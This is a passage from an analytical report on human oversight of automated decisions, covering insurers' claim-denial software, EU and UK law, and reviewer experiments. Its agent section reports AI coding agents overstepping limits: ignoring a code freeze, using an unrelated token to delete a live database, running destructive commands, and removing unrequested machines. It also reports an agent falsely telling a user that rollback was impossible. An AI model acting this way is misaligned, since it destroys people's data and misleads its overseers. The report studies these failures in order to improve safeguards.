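A reviewer who spends t seconds on each case can approve 3,600/t cases an hour. The next table applies this to 60,000 denials, about as many as the busiest Cigna doctor signed in a month. It assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute and a working month of 160 hours.

| Time per case | Cases per hour | Words the reviewer can read | Reviewers needed for 60,000 cases a month |
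|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 in ten seconds) | 18,000 | Less than one | 0.02 |
| 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | About 5 | 0.1 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 120 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 720 | 19 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 2,400 | 63 |

A doctor who reads only five words can learn the patient's name and the procedure, but not whether the patient's history justified an unusual test. Overlooking such a justification is the only kind of error here that a doctor could catch and a matching list could not.

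The total time also limits how many errors anyone can find. If a reviewer has H hours for N cases, and finding an error takes m hours of reading, she can catch at most a share of

H / (N × m)

of the errors, unless something tells her which files to open. At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 cases take 20 hours. Suppose 10% of the denials are wrong and it takes ten minutes to see why. If the reviewer ignored most of the pile and spent her 20 hours reading properly, she would get through 120 files and find about 12 of the 6,000 errors.

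When an insurer denies a treatment as medically unnecessary, it makes a judgment about one patient, and many states require a doctor to review that judgment. An insurer could object that most of these denials need no doctor, because reading the file won't change the answer if the policy excludes a test for a certain condition. It could also point out that Medicare itself uses software to reject wrongly coded claims, but that software does not reject claims on medical grounds.

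A reviewer can spend time on a case without properly reviewing it. The Cigna doctor who rejected van Terheyden's appeal had apparently looked at his records but still applied a circular rule. Better tools can also mislead reviewers. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff should examine. Reviews became faster and denials rose. According to the company's minutes, cited in the Senate report, reviewers had found evidence for denial that the original review had missed. That may be true, but automation bias would also make reviews faster and increase denials.

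A reviewer's record of overruling the algorithm is a better guide to whether she checks its decisions than her job description is. However, someone who never overrules an accurate system may be doing her job well. An auditor could settle the matter by mixing into her caseload proposed denials that independent doctors have already judged wrong. If she approves these at the same rate as the rest, her review is nominal.

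### Does a profitable error defeat anything?

One objection to the discussion so far is that a system that wrongly denies care may have succeeded. An insurer keeps more money when it pays fewer claims, and if its managers wanted that, the system defeats only its stated purpose. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

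Stafford Beer, a British theorist who applied cybernetics to management, gave this objection its best-known form when he said that the purpose of a system is what it does. He wanted analysts to start from a system's observed behaviour instead of its operators' good intentions. He thought it made little sense to say that a system has a purpose it constantly fails to achieve.

The insurers' own documents lend this some support. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated in 2022 that automatically approving hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, while denying them had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. That year it also shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

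Taken literally, though, the maxim doesn't identify a system's purpose, because every system does many things. PxDx denies claims, but it also produces letters and angry customers. Worse, the maxim makes failure impossible by definition. Robodebt's purpose would have been to lose more than half a billion dollars, and MCAS's would have been to crash aircraft, so the maxim is no use to anyone trying to prevent such failures.

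I think the maxim works much better as a rule of evidence. An unwanted result is weak evidence of purpose when it first appears. It is stronger evidence if the owner learns of it, could easily stop it, and carries on. Knight Capital would have paid a great deal to stop its router a minute sooner. Michigan let its software keep accusing people for 22 months while its penalty fund grew. Cigna predicted that denying the nerve test would "create a negative customer experience" and went ahead.

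Even then, an organisation rarely has a single purpose. Some Cigna executives doubted that such fast denials were legal and sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who approved it. Outsiders usually can't establish what everyone involved privately wanted, but they can read the law and the contract. That suggests a workable rule:

1. Take the purpose from the law or contract that gives the system its power over people. If neither states one, use what the owner has told the public.
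2. Compare the result with what would have happened without the system.
3. Ask separately who gained from the difference, and what they did once they knew about it.

The legal purpose should come first because the insurer's power to refuse claims depends on it. The policy allows Cigna to reject a claim because the care was unnecessary, not because rejecting it is profitable. An insurer also can't rewrite the contract after collecting the premiums, whereas it can choose a public goal so vague that no result would count as failure.

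| | Legal or stated purpose | Who gains from a wrong denial | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Refuse only unnecessary care; pay routine claims faster | Cigna, or the employer whose plan it runs | Failed on speed for the nerve test, whose claims Cigna had been paying without review; accuracy unknown |
| nH Predict | Help match patients to the care that Medicare covers | The insurer | Many wrong denials where naviHealth handles requests; the software's share of the blame is unproven |
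| WISeR | Cut wasteful treatment without changing what Medicare covers | The vendor and, in the short run, Medicare | Less use of the targeted treatments, but longer waits; accuracy unknown |

By this rule, none of the three has yet been proven to have a self-defeating outcome as a whole, because nobody has published the error rate among denials that patients did not appeal. An auditor could estimate that rate by having independent doctors review the files for a random sample of denials.

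The remedy also depends on who gains from the errors. An owner that loses money from an error, as Knight did, has a strong reason to install a better check. But an owner that profits from errors also hires the reviewers and sets their pace, so a law that only requires human review may still allow a reviewer to sign 3,000 denials an hour. Changing how the owner is paid would do more. For example, CMS could pay WISeR's vendors for the cost of their reviews, as it does the contractors that normally process Medicare claims.

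Deterring private insurers from wrongful denials would take a penalty. Suppose a wrongful denial saves $350 and 5% of patients appeal and win, so the insurer keeps about $333 on average. To make the practice unprofitable, the fine for each wrongful denial found must exceed about $33,000 if auditors check one denial in a hundred, or about $3,300 if they check one in ten. The Senate subcommittee asked for milder measures, including denial figures for each type of care and audits of insurers whose denial rates jump. In June 2026 the inspector general was still asking CMS to collect those figures regularly.

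## AI agents that act on live systems

Cigna's doctors signed decisions that software had drawn from a fixed list. People who supervise an AI agent have less information to judge it by, because nobody has written down its steps in advance. An agent told to repair a login page may read some files, change one, run the tests and restart a server. It may also delete a database if it has a password that allows this.

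The earlier systems could each do only a few kinds of harm. Robodebt issued debts, and MCAS moved the stabilizer. An AI agent can do whatever its passwords and access tokens let it do on other systems. Like Knight's router, it can do its damage before anyone reacts.

### Where a person can step in

An agent works in a loop:

1. The language model drafts a plan, or just the next step, from the user's request.
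2. It calls a tool, such as a command line, a database or a web service.
3. The tool returns a result, which becomes part of the model's input.
4. The model picks the next step in light of that result, and the loop repeats until the task seems finished.

Developers can ask for a person's approval at several points in this loop.

| When the person approves | What they judge | What can slip through |
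|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | The plan | Steps the agent adds later |
| Before every tool call | One command at a time | Commands that are dangerous only in context |
| When the agent leaves a permitted area | Changes to other folders, use of the network | Harm inside the area |
| Before a destructive action | Deletions and the like | Actions that nobody labelled destructive |
| After a batch of work | All the changes together | Changes that have already taken effect |

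Products usually combine several controls. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes an automatic setting in which the agent can edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Calls to outside tools always need approval if the tool describes them as destructive, so this rule depends on the tool's developers describing it accurately. The system that receives a command can also refuse or delay it, whatever the agent's settings.

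### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from written requests. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. According to SaaStr, he repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. When its database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on live business data.

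An instruction in a prompt influences what a model does, but it does not block a command. The agent could reach the live data because development and production (the version real users rely on) shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised. Any agent with the access needed for development work could therefore also destroy the company's records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

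Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV, and promised a refund and a post-mortem. The company separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its current documentation says the agent reads production data through a read-only copy (Replit), which, unlike the eleven warnings, doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

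### A clean-up that deleted the real platform

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform, described a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a "state file".

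Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup of his course platform, which would save him perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate. The rest took about an hour:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it started to build everything again.
2. He noticed a long list of new resources and cancelled the job, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to find and delete them.
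3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, so that the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run the command "terraform destroy", because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates another way. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.
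5. Terraform deleted the live platform, including the database and its automatic snapshots.

The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS staff found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a fast reply, he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud costs. Using the agent for that task was plainly self-defeating. He still uses an agent, and this case doesn't show whether agents have done him more harm than good overall.

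Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. But Grigorev had later chances to stop the agent, and he was following its work. A request to approve the final command would probably not have helped, since he had read the agent's reason for it and agreed. A list of what the command would delete might have helped, because a list had alerted him earlier that evening. People can better judge whether to approve a step when they can see its consequences as well as the agent's explanation.

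Grigorev called the incident his own fault. He now lets the agent prepare a plan, reads it himself and runs the commands himself.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes an incident on 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

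The agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request that deleted the volume holding the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane says that PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know the token could delete anything. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, did not require confirmation. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

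The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. He concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required.

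Crane's post included what he called the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. Replit's agent had also been wrong about the rollback. But Crane says that the rules matched those in Cursor's prompt and his own project. If so, the agent had been given the rules and deleted the volume anyway.

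### Amazon's dispute over the cause

In December 2025, an AWS cost-management feature failed in one region for 13 hours. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

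Both accounts could be true. Excessive permissions can turn anyone's bad decision into an outage, but they are more dangerous with an agent because, unlike most tools, it can choose to delete an environment when someone has asked for a change to it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production.

Blaming a person is common in these cases. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described an agent that had reportedly wiped a finished season from a Swedish production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Grigorev had the means because he could have stopped the agent at any time, but Crane learned of the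 deletion only after it had happened.

Having a person carry out the agent's suggestions does not always prevent harm either. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages of Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The agent did not need dangerous permissions of its own because the engineer had them.

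### What approving does to the approver

Mitchell and colleagues use the term approval fatigue for the loss of attention in people who approve one step after another. An agent's user has to get their own work done while judging whether each step is safe. Most steps are safe, and studying them delays the work. Approval fatigue can make the user a nominal reviewer, much like the Citigroup trader, even though the user has full authority to refuse.

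An agent also produces reasoning, plans, commands and results faster than a person can follow them, and some of this material changes or disappears as the agent works. Even a simple question, such as why it chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice. Reviewers therefore take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Grigorev took a similar shortcut by trusting the agent's stated reason.

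A developer who no longer writes database commands may gradually get worse at spotting a dangerous one, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described lost skills they had stopped using. Beginners who rely on agents from the start may never learn to spot one at all. Experts are also at risk slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

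The evidence for this is uneven. The study of developers is the most relevant because its participants supervised coding agents. The paper also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but that is weak evidence about whether they would notice a wrong delete command. Other support comes from developers who describe the work as dull. The size of the effect is still uncertain, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research that measures the decline in real workplaces.

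They also describe a more speculative feedback loop. Companies can use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They partly agree with a second objection, that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

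Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest changing the reviewer's job as well as the software. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without an agent, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when the agent's output is approved. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output, as an auditor could with an insurer's denials, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

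### The case for fewer approvals

Some engineers think agents should need human approval much less often. If reviewers say yes to nearly everything, their approvals take time and prevent little. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on it. Tane wants agents to respond first when software breaks, repair what they can, and call a person only when the problem is new. Hochstein compares this to handing a control system over to automation, and argues that agents are the most complex software people have built. He expects some strange failures.

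The approver can be another agent instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI feature in which a second agent approves or denies actions that would take a coding agent outside its permitted area.

Evidence on error rates gives some support to the case for fewer approvals. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a mid-2026 model, says that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". The errors can still be serious. In an internal case described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them and removed three others without asking.

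In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said most cases occurred when the agent had full access with no sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach) and no automatic review. The agent tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says this is extremely rare but should not happen even without these safeguards.

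A handful of reports can't establish an error rate, because they leave out the sessions that went well and the losses nobody reported. Even an error that most users never see can happen often across all users. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a serious deletion. A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would expect one every 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Among a million such developers, there would be about 200 a day.

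Whether approval is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. If p is the chance that a step is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss it would cause and k the cost of the reviewer's time, approving the step pays when

p × c × L > k

Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful and a reviewer's time costs $80 an hour. A reviewer who checks every step spends 15 seconds on each and catches half of the harmful ones. Suppose also that the 1% of steps that look risky include 90% of all harmful steps. A reviewer who checks only that 1% can spend two minutes on each step and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them.

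| Per 10,000 steps | Approve every step | Approve only risky steps |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 100 |
| Reviewer's time | 42 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Cost | $3,333 | $267 |
| Share of harmful steps stopped | 50% | 81% |
| Cost per harmful step stopped | $6,667 | $329 |

On these assumptions, the second reviewer stops more harm for less than a tenth of the cost. Even if the selection contained only half of the harmful steps, the second reviewer would stop 45% of all harmful steps, nearly as many as a reviewer who had to approve every step.

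The main question is whether software can tell which steps are risky. The command "terraform destroy" and the request that deleted PocketOS's volume are easy to recognise. The command that wiped users' home folders would have been harder to recognise, because it was meant to wipe a temporary folder.

### Comparing the safeguards

Requiring approval lowers the chance that a harmful command runs. Other safeguards limit what a command can reach or how much lasting damage it can do.

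| Safeguard | Where it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | PocketOS, AWS | The agent may find a more powerful credential |
| Separate test copy | Replit | Fails if one credential opens both copies |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS | Somebody must notice in time |
| Independent backup | Replit, Grigorev, PocketOS | May be old or broken |
| Approval of high-stakes steps | PocketOS; Grigorev, if he had seen what would go | Depends on attention and on recognising the step |

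Permissions have to be narrow for everything an agent can find, not only for what its user meant to give it. PocketOS's agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. Internally, OpenAI restricts where Codex can write, blocks unwanted network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such limits sometimes stop legitimate work, which tempts people to loosen them.

A separate test copy protects the live system only if the agent cannot get out of the copy. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it. In July 2026, a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, created a risk when the model acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute says no harm resulted.

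Delaying deletions gives people time to reverse mistakes that an agent makes too quickly for them to stop. Within a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through its API would also take 48 hours to become final. With that delay, someone at PocketOS would have had two days to notice the mistake instead of nine seconds. The drawbacks are small, mostly extra storage and a wait for anyone who wants their data deleted immediately.

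Backups help with any deletion, but only if they survive it. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with the database, and the Swedish producers had to recut their season from the raw footage because the backup system had failed. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it, so he should learn of a broken backup within a day.

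These four safeguards don't require a person to read every command, so they should come before approval. But delays and backups cannot take back a payment, an e-mail or a leaked customer record. Human approval is most useful for actions like these, as long as there are few enough for a person to review each one properly.

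## Laws that require a human in the decision, and whether the human helps

Laws in many countries allow software to help decide on people's loans, jobs and benefits as long as a human stays involved. Few of these laws specify how many decisions one person may review or how well the review has to work. If reviewers miss most errors, such a law achieves little. It defeats its purpose if it also leads agencies to adopt risky systems they would otherwise have rejected.

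### What the laws demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. The article applies to simple formulas as well as neural networks.

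The law's reach depends heavily on how courts read the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people's creditworthiness and passes the scores to banks, which decide on the loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

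Article 22 therefore still covers a score that a bank nearly always follows, even if an employee signs the decision. The court did not say how often the bank must follow the score for Article 22 to apply, so the outcome of a dispute will probably depend on what the staff do in practice.

Article 22 is still part of EU law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) lists the Article 22 right to human intervention among the safeguards regulators rely on. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to clarify that a company may use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

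Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on hiring, credit or public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that under this article a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. The overseer must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

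The text of Article 14 reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) requires that overseers be able to keep in mind that they may trust the system's output too much or without thinking, which it calls automation bias. Overseers who are aware of this bias may still fail to resist it.

No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to the law firm Cooley. It will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first.

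The EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would therefore probably not cover a formula like Robodebt's income averaging or a list like the one Cigna uses to deny claims, although such systems have done some of the most damage. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this exclusion.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow most fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). People must be able to learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) describes the change as a shift from banning such decisions with exceptions to allowing them with conditions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use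 sensitive data, such as health records (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

The British text is clearer than the EU's in that it treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. HMRC maintained that its travel checks involved no automated decisions because a member of staff decided each suspension of Child Benefit. Under the new definition, it would also have to show that the employee's involvement was meaningful, which would be hard when the employee had no information about whether the parent had come home. The new rules apply to the scheme HMRC relaunched in March 2026, but not to the 2025 suspensions.

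### Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is the best-known critic of these laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. He found three approaches to human oversight and objected to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
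|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Most high-stakes systems already have a person at the end, and a nominal reviewer is enough to comply |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Green argues that the right to request human review after a decision doesn't solve the problem, because people must first suffer the harm and then know how to complain.

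"Meaningful" human input usually means having the authority to override the system, understanding how it works, and considering all the relevant information. Green cites evidence against relying on any of these. American judges have full authority to override risk scores, but in several places they have mostly used it to detain people whose scores supported release. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

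Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and so has no use if it may only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway.

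The rules also shift blame onto the staff who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and his department, not the detective, had chosen the system.

A more recent example is Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions. The public register that lists it stresses that a caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may see the tool as simply applying the law and managers may expect them to follow it.

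Oversight laws defeat their purpose if the reviewers fail, as Green argues, and the laws also lead governments to use harmful systems they would otherwise have rejected. If Green is right only about the reviewers, the laws are merely useless. His evidence that the laws have led to such use consists of examples, and nobody has counted the systems involved. *Loomis* is probably his best example, because the court made judges' discretion a condition for using the score.

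Michigan's unemployment agency is a counterexample. Federal rules require a public employee to decide fraud cases, which gave the US Department of Labor grounds to challenge the software's automatic findings. Such a requirement can therefore help a regulator even if the human would have caught few errors. However, Michigan's later ban on fraud findings based "solely" on a computer's match has the gap that Green describes.

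### Proof before use

Green wants agencies to prove in two stages, before they use a system, that the system and its supervision work. He does not want to remove people from decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

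| | Decision needs little judgment | Decision needs much judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people; use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people; use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together must test the combination, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It must also keep monitoring them afterwards. In the proposal's second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

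This is stricter than the AI Act. Public bodies and some companies will have to describe their human oversight in an assessment before they use a high-risk system, but they won't have to show that reviewers catch errors.

Green's plan would probably have worked well against Robodebt if officials had been honest. Few councils or parliaments would have approved the scheme after seeing the department's 2014 comparison of averaged and hand-calculated debts. But officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and might have left out the comparison too, so someone independent would have had to run it.

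HMRC's 2024 pilot was close to what Green proposes, since staff tested the process on real cases and an outside board reviewed the results. But HMRC then removed the payroll check, so the process it rolled out differed from the one it had tested. An approval should therefore lapse when an agency changes the data, the reviewers or the order of the checks.

### Two early studies with different answers

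Experiments can test whether reviewers are able to do the job. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied a score that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. In June 2018 they recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the risk for each. A random group of 304 also saw the score, and the other 250 did not.

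| | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The study's own figures show that the score made people more accurate, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that it did not. But people using the score still made worse predictions than the score alone. Participants could not tell how accurate the score was on the cases they saw, and the more confident ones performed worse. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced them 26% more strongly if the defendant was Black.

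The participants had little chance of predicting more accurately than the score, because the profiles they saw contained the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge at a real hearing may learn something that isn't in the software's data, for example that the defendant has just found a job.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information to work with. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk of calls from 1 to 20. It flagged the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. A technical fault then fed the software wrong data, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

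The fault created a natural experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the score was introduced. They compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones the software should have shown. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which is a modest difference.

The screeners did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Social workers who followed up these investigations offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had evidently noticed real signs of risk.

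De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could look up the family's records themselves, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. Screeners could therefore see correct data that the software had missed. The study doesn't show that they could spot a bad prediction based on correct data, which is harder. It also doesn't show whether screeners trained after the score was introduced would do as well. Bainbridge worried about this kind of loss of skill.

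### More recent experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group worked alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

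The professionals followed both kinds of advice equally often, although the researchers had told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants tended to choose women when they had no advice, showed no preference with the fair AI, and tended to choose men with the generic AI.

This is poor evidence for blind obedience, because participants often ignored the advice. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The result is more worrying for Article 14, which relies on overseers knowing a system's faults. These participants had been warned and were free to disagree, but they also earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. In later interviews, some said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

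A University of Washington experiment on hiring found that people's choices mirrored biased AI recommendations. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the bias was visible only across several choices, and a person who reviews one case at a time could easily miss it.

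Reviewers have a better chance with face recognition, because people can compare faces without knowing how the software does it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs each (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, October 2026). Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial software had mistaken for the same person, and three showed genuine matches.

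The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches that the software makes only at its loosest setting, and 21% of those it still makes at its strictest. At a stricter setting, the software matches two strangers only if they look more alike, so the remaining mistakes are also harder for people to catch.

The stricter setting is still much safer overall. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people. If it wrongly matches one in 1,000, reviewers receive 1,000 false matches and miss at least 85. If it wrongly matches one in 100,000, they receive ten and miss about two. A regulator who looked only at the share of errors that reviewers catch would prefer the looser setting.

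The volunteers did not see the software's result, so the experiment measures how well they judge matches by eye, without any automation bias. Real reviewers usually know that the software has reported a match, and might miss more errors.

The AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people at a distance before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each missed 21% of false matches independently, both would miss about 4%. But two strangers who look alike to one reviewer will probably look alike to the other, so the real figure would be higher.

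AI can also help the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt cases in which the debtor has not responded, so the court may rule for the creditor by default. Someone has to check the creditor's documents, because otherwise the debtor could lose even if, for example, the debt is too old or the address is wrong. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut their time by more than a quarter. The citations let reviewers check the evidence in the original documents instead of having to trust a score.

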